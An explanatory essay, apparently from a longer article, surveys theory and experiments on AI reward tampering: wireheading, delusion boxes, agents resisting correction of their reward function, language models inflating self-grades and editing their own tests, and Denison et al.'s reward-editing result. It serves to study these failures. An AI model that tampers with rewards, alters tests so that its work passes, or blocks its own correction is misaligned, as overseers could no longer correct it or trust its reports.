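- R₀ is the agent's present reward function, and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the ones it will have after one, two and three steps.
- h₁, h₂ and h₃ are everything that has happened by those times, apart from the edits.
- γ is the discount factor.
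- E_keep is the average over possible futures if the agent carries on with its present policy whatever it does to itself.
- E_real is the average if each edit changes the agent's policy as it really would.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the reward function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present function but overlooks that an edit will change its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present function but foresees how each edit will change its behaviour.

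The hedonistic agent's best plan is to replace its reward function with one that always gives 1. Every term in the sum then has its highest possible value, so the total reaches its maximum of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). The agent would choose this plan even if it foresaw how it would behave afterwards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe a program that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it type in a new reward function. Once it has set its reward to 1, it has no reason to play well and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back. This is wireheading in the usual sense, although Everitt and colleagues reserve that word for agents that falsify their inputs.

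An ignorant agent is indifferent to edits. It expects to behave the same way afterwards and scores that behaviour with the same function, so no edit changes the total score it expects. This makes it prone to accidents like one of the paper's examples of self-modification, in which a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its own computer. An ignorant rover would not count that damage as a loss.

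A realistic agent makes only harmless edits. Suppose a new policy would do worse than the current one, by the agent's present function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so the new policy scores lower on average, and an agent that chooses well would not adopt it. The same argument applies at every later step. Bill Hibbard had already shown that at least one of the best policies never modifies itself. The newer theorem is stronger because it shows that none of the best policies makes harmful edits.

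The theorem covers only situations that the agent encounters, so an edited policy could behave badly in situations that never arise. It also assumes that the agent knows what every edit will do, which a real program would have to learn. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well by its original reward function, since it maximises that function.

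### Two edits for the bookkeeper

Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example can make one permanent edit before the first evening, either cutting the reward for comedy from 5 to 0 or setting every reward to 10, the top of the scale. Each evening the bookkeeper watches a comedy, fills in a form or sits in a chair. Sitting in a chair is worth 0 by both the present reward function and the bookkeeper's considered aims. The forms never run out. With a discount factor of 0.95, receiving an amount every evening forever is worth 20 times that amount.

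Without an edit, the bookkeeper watches comedy every night. After the reward for comedy is cut, the bookkeeper fills in forms. If every activity gives a reward of 10, the bookkeeper has no reason to prefer any of them, and we can suppose they stay in the chair.

| How the bookkeeper judges | No edit | Comedy cut to 0 | Everything set to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 2.9 | **200** |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
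| Realistic | **100** | 2.9 | 0 |
| Considered aims, with foresight | 20 | **160** | 0 |

The hedonistic bookkeeper sets every reward to 10. The ignorant one might do anything. The realistic one leaves the reward function alone because it judges the change by the present function, under which an evening of forms is worth only 0.146 and an evening of comedy is worth 5. Only the bookkeeper who judges by considered aims makes the reward cut.

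If an agent already follows the best policy by its present reward function, an edit can only lead to a policy that is equally good or worse by that function. An agent that judges edits only by its present reward function will therefore never see cutting a reward as an improvement. It has a reason to make a corrective edit only if it also has some other standard.

A poor planner is a partial exception. The bookkeeper who could see only one evening ahead earned more overall after getting an extra 2 for sorting receipts. If that bookkeeper could somehow look further ahead when judging edits than when planning evenings, adding the 2 would look worthwhile even by the original function, and so might cutting a reward that kept getting in the way of a larger one. But these edits would only help the bookkeeper get what the original function already rewarded, without correcting the function itself.

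### Where another standard could come from

One possible source is distance in time. Ainslie's hyperbolic curve divides a reward by 1 + k × delay, so people can prefer one thing well in advance and another when the time comes. If k is 0.1 per day, then on the evening itself the comedy is worth 5 to the bookkeeper and the form is worth −2 + 10/4 = 0.5. A hundred days earlier, the comedy is worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and the form is worth −2/11 + 10/14, or about 0.53. A bookkeeper who could edit their rewards that far ahead would cut the reward for the comedy. The bookkeeper's preference changes with the delay even though the reward function stays the same.

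Learning is another source of disagreement between an agent's value function and its reward function, as Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design*. A plan earns no reward until it is carried out, so the agent has to judge plans by their learned value. Training pulls the value function towards the reward function only after the agent has acted, so the two can differ widely about things the agent has never tried. For example, many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would give them a lot of reward, but they decide based on its learned value, which is low.

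Some people go further and change the reward to fit the value. Byrnes's examples are people who take disulfiram for alcoholism or naltrexone for opioid addiction. Naltrexone more closely resembles cutting the reward for comedy, because it removes a reward, while disulfiram adds a punishment.

An example with invented numbers shows why removing the reward matters. Suppose a person gives a drug a learned value of −3, but taking it brings a reward of 5. With a step size of one half, a single dose raises the learned value to −3 + ½ × 8 = 1, and the person is now inclined to take the drug again. If naltrexone reduces the reward to 0, the same dose raises the learned value only to −1.5. Further doses bring it closer to 0 but never above it, so the person remains disinclined to take the drug.

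Someone who is already addicted will also have a high learned value for the drug, at least when it is within reach. But on Byrnes's account, learned values attach to whatever a person is thinking about, and the thought of another year of addiction may have a very low value. If the person is thinking mainly about that at breakfast, they take the tablet.

A learned value that differs from reward isn't necessarily a considered aim. A person with a fear of flying values flights much less than the reward they would get from going, and most such people would like to lose the fear. In the standard theory, learned value is a forecast of reward, so any lasting gap between the two is an error. The person who takes naltrexone is different because, on reflection, they endorse their learned value over the reward.

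The theory that reward is evidence about some further quantity offers a third possibility. If de Font-Reaulx is right, people can correct a reward for the same reason they can correct for an optical illusion. This would make corrective edits easy to understand, but the agent would need other evidence about that quantity.

### Why full agreement with reward would be dangerous

Byrnes argues that designers should not want an agent's learned values to match its reward function as closely as possible, because reward functions contain mistakes. An agent whose values fit the function too well will also value what the function rewards by mistake. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the agent might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. In the extreme case, the agent values the reward signal itself and wireheads.

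The simplest remedy is to stop updating the agent's values after it has learned to care about roughly the right things but before it learns to exploit the reward function. Byrnes thinks this is too crude, and that it would be better to block only certain updates in certain situations. Either way, the agent's values depend on what it happened to experience first and on how it extends ideas like "approval" to situations it has never encountered. Byrnes has no neat solution to this.

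A designer also cannot count on experience to correct a bad value. If an agent wrongly assigns a high value to copying itself onto the internet, it receives the low reward only after it has escaped. If it wrongly assigns a high value to editing its reward function, any low reward would likewise come only after the edit, which may have removed that low reward.

How an agent uses its scoring rule can also keep it from wireheading. In *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017), Abram Demski contrasts two designs. One agent predicts what its scoring rule will output, so it gives a high rating to a plan that forces the output up. The other predicts what will happen in the world and scores that with its current rule, so it rates the same plan only by its consequences. This second agent is close to the realistic agent. Byrnes thinks people and brain-like machines are closer to the second design than the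 first, except that reward keeps revising the values they judge by. For example, people can learn from reading that cocaine would be intensely rewarding without becoming addicted to it.

### Does a trained agent aim at reward at all?

The case for expecting wireheading starts with an agent that maximises reward by definition. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give such an agent a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that can replace anything the agent observes. The agent writes the box's program. The agent's reward is part of what it observes, so the best program is one that always shows a reward of 1.

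They also estimate when an agent that isn't sure the box exists would start using it. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects to earn without using it. Using the box is worth more than P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

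P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 starts by the time it is two thirds sure. One that already expects 0.9 has less to gain and may wait until it is 91% sure.

Two agents with other goals also use the box. An agent that wants to reach some goal, as judged by its observations, uses it to show itself that it has succeeded. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly uses it to make them monotonous. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau consider, only the one that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from it. They present these results as arguments, with full proofs only where possible.

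A wireheading agent may still be active. Ring and Orseau compare it with a human drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason and can still receive information from the world. They also consider what happens when the world can damage the agent's program. In a simplified case where damage turns the agent into a simpleton that gets no reward, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. It can get a reward of 1 for as long as it remains intact, so only damage can reduce its reward. A designer who plans to switch it off and repair it would be a source of damage.

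*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a different reason to expect tampering. The agent must infer its goal from its rewards, but it cannot determine from its observations whether the reward was for something in the world or for the sending of the reward itself.

For example, suppose a robot tidies a house and its owner presses a button to reward it. The robot earns an average reward of 0.8 a day. One hypothesis is that tidiness brings reward, and another is that pressing the button does. Both fit everything the robot has seen. It can test them by pressing the button itself while the house is untidy. If reward depends on tidiness, the robot loses 0.8 that day and goes back to tidying. If reward depends on the button, it can have a reward of 1 every day from now on, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the extra 0.2 a day is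 worth 4. The test is worthwhile if the robot gives the button hypothesis a probability of more than one in six.

Cohen and colleagues consider several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that care only about the near future and agents that imitate people, but they have concerns about all of them. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen writes that the argument rests on six assumptions. If they hold, a sufficiently advanced agent that plans far ahead in an unfamiliar environment would cause everyone to die. Cohen puts the probability of such a catastrophe above 35%.

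In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) denies that training would normally produce an agent like this. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward, so being good at earning reward isn't enough to qualify.

Turner also gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations were active in the robot's network at the time, which were mostly for recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. The robot may later learn how the button works, but thinking about the button has never earned it reward. It can also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. If it now cares about rubbish, it has a good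 reason not to press. A realistic agent reasons this way, using its learned values rather than its present reward function, and Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead.

Turner also answers two common arguments for the opposite view:

- Some algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward. But the proofs assume that the learner explores thoroughly enough to discover every source of reward. A learner of that kind would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.
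- Training selects agents that earn a lot of reward. But if the goal in every training environment is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red objects. Evolution selected for fitness, and most people don't make fitness their aim.

Turner concedes that a robot might learn to keep hitting the button if it hits it by accident early in training, so trainers should keep the button out of its reach until it can understand the consequences. Turner also concedes that some people seem to care mainly about feeling good, and thinks most people would choose the enjoyment of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza they didn't enjoy.

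The essay is also narrower in scope than its title suggests. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without building a model of where rewards come from. A program that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is aiming at reward, at least while it plans. People also plan ahead for important decisions, so the essay's comparison with people is weaker than it looks.

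Critics have replied that even this limit is unreliable. Suppose a simple network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. It learns to pull left. If the rewarded lever changes after training ends, the network keeps pulling left forever, so it isn't pursuing reward. Now give the network a memory of its recent rewards, and train it by the same method while the rewarded lever changes repeatedly. After training ends, it will change levers after a few failures. The method has produced a network that seeks reward, even though the method itself contained no plan to do so.

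Language models raise another difficulty because they have read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, whereas Turner's robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a true reward optimiser. The earlier test on versions of o3 suggests that training can at least make a model's goals involve the grader. But a model that aims to satisfy a grader may not aim to change the grader's output.

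The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The formal results show what a perfect reward maximiser would do, which Turner doesn't dispute. Turner's claim is about what training produces, and theorems about perfect maximisers can't settle that. Not every system trained with reward necessarily seeks it, but it would be a mistake to rely on a system not seeking it, particularly if the system plans ahead and understands how its training works.

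### Tracing the incentive to tamper

If a designer can't be sure what an agent will come to want, it helps to build one that would gain nothing by tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for such designs using causal diagrams. A diagram has a node for each action, state of the world, reward function and reward, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. An agent has an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the influence along it may be zero.

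In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect its reward by changing the world, as the designer wants. If the agent can edit its reward function, its actions can also affect the reward by changing that function.

They illustrate this with the rocks and diamonds from their toy world. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but by mistake the reward function initially rewards rocks. A user stands on one square, and corrects the function if the agent passes. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. Different designs lead to very different behaviour:

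| How the agent judges the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward function in place at the time | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, foreseeing changes | Avoids the user and the two squares, and collects rocks |
| By its present function, ignoring changes | Neither avoids the user nor edits its rewards, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| By its best estimate of what the user intends | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
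| By the function it would have had if it had simply gone to the user and stayed there | Collects diamonds |

The first three designs resemble the hedonistic, realistic and ignorant agents, but the ranking has changed. The realistic agent did best when its original function was right, but here the function is wrong and the agent protects the mistake. The ignorant agent's indifference, which made it likely to damage itself, now lets the user correct it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. A designer may make this choice unintentionally by picking a learning algorithm. Q-learning, a common method that estimates values as if the agent will always choose the best action later, may naturally ignore changes, while some versions of SARSA, a similar method, may naturally take them into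 account.

These remedies assume that certain causal links are absent. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions. This assumption would fail if other people or programs could inspect the function, because the agent might then rewrite it to look more cooperative. The function must also score the state of the world, not itself. If the agent foresees changes to the function rather than ignoring them, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change it just to see how the user reacts.

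An agent that tries to learn what the user intends has a better reason to accept correction, because each correction is evidence of those intentions. But the agent never observes the intentions directly, so the designer has to specify in advance how the user's feedback relates to them. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent also has an incentive to get more information, which it could do by asking the user politely or by forcing the user to answer.

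The agent in the table's last row doesn't need this specification, because it can learn how the user behaves and predict what they would have done. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case. Both approaches can take a lot of computing power.

### Protecting the function but faking its input

An agent that leaves its reward function intact can still feed it false information. The realistic chess program wouldn't change its reward function to a constant 1, but Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule out the program altering the chess software to report wins. Similarly, Ring and Orseau note that the delusion box would still be used by Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial.

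In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. When it then walks to the goal area, its reward function counts the pictures as diamonds. A designer could in principle avoid this with a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history and rewards only one exact sequence of moves, but anyone who knew the right sequence could program it in directly.

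A more practical idea is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world, not for what its camera shows. An agent that tapes a picture to its own lens then gains nothing, because it knows it is looking at a picture. Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this is the natural way to avoid wireheading. The agent needs an accurate model of its environment, but Hibbard doesn't think this is a serious objection, because an agent with a bad model has more urgent problems, such as mistaking dangerous objects for harmless ones.

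Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add that the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by adopting beliefs that the function misinterprets. If the way the agent represents its beliefs changes as it learns, an unchanged reward function could start to reward the opposite of what it rewarded before. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model of the world from changing.

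Designers can combine this approach with an agent that ignores changes to its reward function. Under the stated assumptions, the resulting agent has no incentive to tamper with either the function or its input. The designer still has to supply a good reward function, because an agent rewarded for the number of tax forms it submits could submit blank ones without tampering with the count.

### Correction and self-protection

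To correct its own reward, an agent needs to foresee what an edit will do and judge that edit by a standard the edit doesn't change. The same two abilities also let it resist correction by others.

The bookkeeper's program for drafting tax forms invents expenses and claims a refund of 20 per form. If the bookkeeper rewarded it for the money kept instead of the refund claimed, it would claim 10. If the program is a realistic agent, it scores this change by its present reward function, which gives 10 less for every form. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, or to behave well until the bookkeeper stops checking.

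Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe two related problems. Designers may want an agent to begin with a rough reward function and improve it as it learns more about what people value. But a realistic agent would judge those later improvements by the rough version, and might edit itself to stop learning. Designers may also make an agent try actions at random so that it doesn't settle too early on a mistaken view of the world. Random actions usually lower its expected reward, so it might edit itself to stop taking them.

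Byrnes raises the same worry about naltrexone. A person who takes it to bring a reward in line with their values sees the change as clearly good. But Byrnes asks the reader to imagine being the programmer who wrote the reward function to shape the agent's aims. Those aims become much harder to predict if the agent can edit the function.

The bookkeeper who cuts the reward for comedy, the person who takes naltrexone and the program that blocks its correction are all preventing reward from training them into something they don't want to become. People generally approve of taking naltrexone because they agree that the addiction is worse than the treatment. Before a robot disabled its own training so that it would always keep tidying, its designer would need to be certain that tidying was the right aim.

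## What have artificial agents done when given control of their reward?

Researchers have let simulated agents and small language models control their own rewards, and most of these learners got worse at their tasks or abandoned them. Abandoning the task was the best way to earn reward in some experiments, but in others the learner ended up with less reward than it could have had.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) gives a simple demonstration in which tampering is clearly the agent's best option. The agent plans six steps ahead and searches a maze for a square that dispenses reward. Another square lets it alter its own senses so that every reward it perceives is about 10¹⁶. The agent searches normally until that square comes within its planning range, then heads straight for it. After that it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same enormous reward. The theory of tampering incentives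 predicts this behaviour for an agent that plans to maximise reward.

### A reward that could never pay more than 0.75

Metoyer tested a case in which an agent does not benefit from giving up the task. The agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ 640), so an agent that gets there in 17 steps receives about 0.976.

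The agent also has three needs, to explore, to grasp things and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and stays between 0 and 1. Seeing something new reduces the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object removes the second, and opening or closing the door removes the third. The agent's drive, D, combines the three, and the agent earns reward when its drive falls:

D = explore² + grasp² + open²

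reward for relief = D before the step − D after it

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards for relief add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The terms in the middle cancel, as they did for potential-based bonuses. The final drive can't be negative, so the total is at most 0.75 whatever the agent does. Discounting doesn't raise this limit, because the total is then

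D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

and both of the amounts subtracted from D₀ are zero or more.

Metoyer then gave the agent a reset action that sets all three needs to 0. Using it on the first step earns a reward of 0.75 immediately and leaves no needs to reduce. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, after 40 more steps each has risen to 0.25 and the drive to 0.1875. The agent loses 0.1875 in reward during those steps, and a second reset only recovers that loss.

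An agent that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75. Metoyer worked out the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts. At this rate of growth, resetting once and then taking the shortest route always earned at least 1.477, even with discounting, so the agent had no reason to abandon the task. The best plan used the reset once or twice and still solved the task. In a simplified version of the grid, using the reset earned only 0.012 more than never using it, which gave the agent very little reason to use it.

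### The agents failed anyway

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that gradually makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. With the reset available, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, where the agent had to pick up a ball behind a locked door, none of the 20 runs succeeded with the reset and all 20 succeeded without it. Metoyer had predicted that 6 of the 20 would succeed.

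Unlike the rats that pressed a lever until they were exhausted, these trained agents used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings. An agent choosing at random would use it on about 14%. Their behaviour was generally close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. This was enough to collect 93% to 96% of the maximum reward for relief, but less than half the total reward of the best plan.

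In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually by chance and early in training. It failed to master the task in 77 of those runs, and had ever partly learned it in only 7 of the 77. Most of the failures therefore weren't cases of an agent learning the task and then abandoning it.

Metoyer proposes that an agent acting at random already uses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, and that the frequent small rewards for relief then drown out the occasional reward for reaching the goal. PPO may make this worse by rescaling its learning signal within each batch of experience. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, and the existing runs can't settle it. Agents trained without the rescaling also failed, but so did agents that had only the task reward.

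With the rescaling on, 11 of 20 runs learned from the task reward alone. Adding the reward for relief raised this to 20 of 20, but also adding the reset, which let the agent take that reward without earning it, lowered it to 1 of 20.

Charging the agent for each reset solved the problem if the price was high enough:

| Cost of each reset | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
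| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

An agent acting at random uses the reset about 91 times in a full episode. At a penalty of 0.1 per use, the total penalty is 9.1, far more than relief can add. In 7 of the 20 runs at that penalty, the agents still used the reset at least once per episode, and they learned more slowly than agents without it, but all of them learned. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 would. This was one of 9 hypotheses out of 23 that failed. Metoyer recorded all of the hypotheses before the runs and reported them all, which makes the successful ones easier to believe.

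When their needs grew quickly, up to 18 of 20 agents without a reset also wasted time by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it. This lowered their reward, because their other two needs stayed high. In the second task, nearly all the agents that started doing this soon stopped.

All these runs used one algorithm with almost the same settings, and other settings might have avoided the failure. Metoyer calculated the best plans for an agent that can see the whole layout, whereas the real agents saw only a small area around them. But the agents without a reset had the same limited view, and most of them learned.

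### Models that graded themselves

In the experiments by Africa and Ting, the learner had no reason to do the task at all. They proved that manipulating a reward is always the best choice under three conditions:

- The agent can influence the measurement that sets its reward.
- It can do this in every situation, for as long as it likes.
- Manipulation always pays more than honest work.

Suppose manipulation always gives the maximum reward of 1 and honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that always manipulates receives a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can achieve. An agent that does one round of honest work and then whatever is best receives at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so it loses at least 1 − r. For example, if r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the agent receives 10 by always manipulating and at most 9.8 by doing one round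 of honest work first. Metoyer's reset doesn't meet the third condition, because it gives no reward until the needs have grown again.

Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three arrangements. In the first, an outside score set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

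When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward came from an outside score instead, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Accuracy here means overlap with the wording of a reference summary, so even a good summary can score well below 1.

Grade inflation fell but did not end when the grade no longer affected the reward. For summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when it set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so more than half of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the models were not overconfident when the grade did not affect the reward.

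Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward. This seems doubtful, because correct answers added nothing to the reward in this setup. Mistral could probably do single-digit sums before training, and the training did not penalize correct answers.

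One can also object that the models weren't really tampering, since the researchers had set the training program to use the grade as the reward. The experiment is still a fair warning to developers who let a model help judge its own work.

### Models that learned from their own agreement

Checking a model's answers takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for rewards that don't require known correct answers. In one common method, the model answers the same question several times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most frequent one. Other methods reward the model for confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to its words. These rewards depend on how the model already tends to answer, though the model doesn't grade itself.

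In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewarding agreement worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tuned five rewards of this kind, and nearly every setting eventually led to the same decline. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 training steps.

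Rewarding agreement among a program's answers strengthens whichever answer is already the most common. In this invented example, the bookkeeper's program calculates the same refund many times. It gets 400 in 40% of its attempts and the correct amount, 450, in 35%. Each round of training doubles the odds that it answers 400.

| Round | Attempts giving 400 | Attempts giving 450 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
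| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 4 | 91% | 5% |

If 450 had been slightly ahead at the start, the same training would have made the program more accurate, which is why these methods can work early on. He and colleagues prove that a model trained this way ends up always giving its initial majority answer if the majority never changes and each update strengthens it. They also trained their model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three, and on the other 22 it just became more certain.

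Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. Training on 128 problems or fewer caused no collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more certain of its wrong answers, yet it improved on other problems. They think that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, so its general ability survives. Becoming more decisive could then help it on problems where it already favored the right answer.

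### How the models collapse

Collapsed models can be confidently wrong in different ways, depending on the reward. He et al. found that multiplying the probabilities of all the words in an answer to get the reward makes the model write too little. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a three-word answer scores 0.73. Rewards based on average uncertainty instead made the model repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Rewarding agreement, or self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with random guessing, caused a more gradual decline.

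*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) reports much more sudden failures from similar rewards. Rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model for agreement cut its score on school maths problems from 71.8% to 0% within 20 training steps. The model wrote longer and longer answers that ended in the same result. Rewarding self-certainty shrank the answers from about 990 word-pieces to about 100 and turned them into a fixed template. The two teams used different models and settings, so the type of reward doesn't fully determine how a model fails.

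### Why more randomness is not enough

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) uses a mathematical model of training on a single problem to show that raising a model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, slows its collapse onto one answer but does not prevent it. At a higher temperature, the bookkeeper's program might give 400 in 37% of attempts and 450 in 36%. Training still strengthens 400 because it is still ahead. The collapse is slower because the program's underlying preferences have to change more to produce the same change in its answers.

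A bonus for rare answers can prevent collapse, if it is large enough. Suppose the program makes eight attempts, and seven give the majority answer. An answer that appears N times gets a bonus of −c × ln(N/8), where c sets the size of the bonus and ln is the natural logarithm. The rewards are

majority answer: 1 + c × ln(8/7)

the other answer: c × ln 8

The rare answer earns more if c × ln 7 is greater than 1, so c must be above about 0.514. Hwang and Hwang tested c = 0.6 on 128 maths problems, in six runs. At the end, the model had collapsed onto one answer on at most 2% of the problems they counted, compared with 66% to 79% without the bonus. They trained the model with GRPO, which also rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. Adding the same bonus after the rescaling didn't prevent collapse, because a bonus added at that stage needs to be two to three times as large.

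The bonus made individual answers worse, with a single attempt right 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without it. But at least one of 32 attempts was right on 71.0% of problems with the bonus and 56.1% without it. This is useful only to someone who can identify the right attempt. When Hwang and Hwang had a separate model choose among 32 attempts, it chose correctly on 56.9% of problems with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but on 60.3% before any of this training. The bonus also can't make 450 overtake 400, because it treats all answers alike.

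Joarder and colleagues combined rewards for agreement and self-certainty, hoping each would prevent the other's type of failure. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Accuracy on school maths fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. They then added a penalty on changes to the 2% of word-pieces that contributed most to the loss of variety. With it, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters kept 89% to 97% of their best scores on two maths tests at step 340, when training ended. These results are encouraging, but they come from single runs, and a longer run might still have collapsed.

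A model can improve using rewards it generates itself if the task is easy to check. In experiments by He and colleagues, models solved puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, then judged whether their own solutions were correct. About 200 steps into training, the judgements became less accurate as the model found ways to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered and real performance kept rising. One model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Solving such a puzzle requires a search, but checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic, so the model has less room to misjudge its own solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), argues more generally that a reward is easier to exploit when it depends less on independent evidence.

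### When a model can change its own tests

A program's tests are an independent check only if the model can't alter them. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) deliberately let two small language models change the tests that determined their reward, but didn't tell the models to change them.

Many early attempts to alter the tests failed because the models' own code couldn't pass the altered versions either. The models went back to solving the problems honestly but were not good enough to earn much reward. They then returned to tampering and found a way that worked. By the end, one model tampered in 99.9% of attempts and the other in 78.9%.

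The models also became worse at programming. When Wu and Tang took away the models' access to the tests, the first model solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy that had never been able to tamper. The second solved 1.9%, compared with 6.8% for its copy.

Whether a model went back to tampering depended partly on how much reward it could earn by solving problems properly. When given easier problems, the model that was better at programming kept solving them properly. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions it could learn from at each step, it began tampering again, and it began sooner when the limit was lower. Reward for real success was also rare at first for Metoyer's agents, but Wu and Tang's models did find a strategy that earned more than trying to solve the problems.

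Wu and Tang lowered the reward when a model's internal activity suggested that it was taking a shortcut. Tampering rates fell to 24.9% and 15.1%, and the models recovered some of their programming ability. Wu and Tang acknowledge that it is generally simpler to prevent a model from changing its tests.

Models can also learn to tamper with their reward without practising it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a new task in which it could edit its own reward. The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

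### Which remedy fits which failure?

| Experiment | What the learner controlled | Did abandoning the task pay best? | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metoyer | The needs behind its reward | No | Charging 0.1 per reset |
| Africa and Ting | The grade used as its reward | The task made no difference | An outside score |
| He and colleagues | The answers that set the standard | Agreement paid, right or wrong | Few problems, or answers that are easy to check |
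| Wu and Tang | The tests of its code | Yes, when honest success was rare | Removing access, or partly a penalty |

A small penalty worked for Metoyer's agents because the task was already worth more than the resets. It would not work for a model that gives itself a reward of 1 for any answer, unless the penalty exceeded what the model gained by inflating its grade. Even then, the model would have no reason to answer well unless its reward depended on the answer.

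Metoyer's results also show a limit of the theory of incentives, since a designer could prove that an agent has nothing to gain by giving up its task and still end up with an agent that never learns the task. Designers therefore need to test what the agent does as well as which behaviour earns the most reward.

Not all of these failures are evidence that the learners were trying to control their reward. Aslanides's agent planned its tampering, but Metoyer's agents mostly acted at random, and the models trained on agreement had no separate reward control to take over. None of these experiments shows how often a capable model would choose to tamper if it understood its training and had a good alternative.

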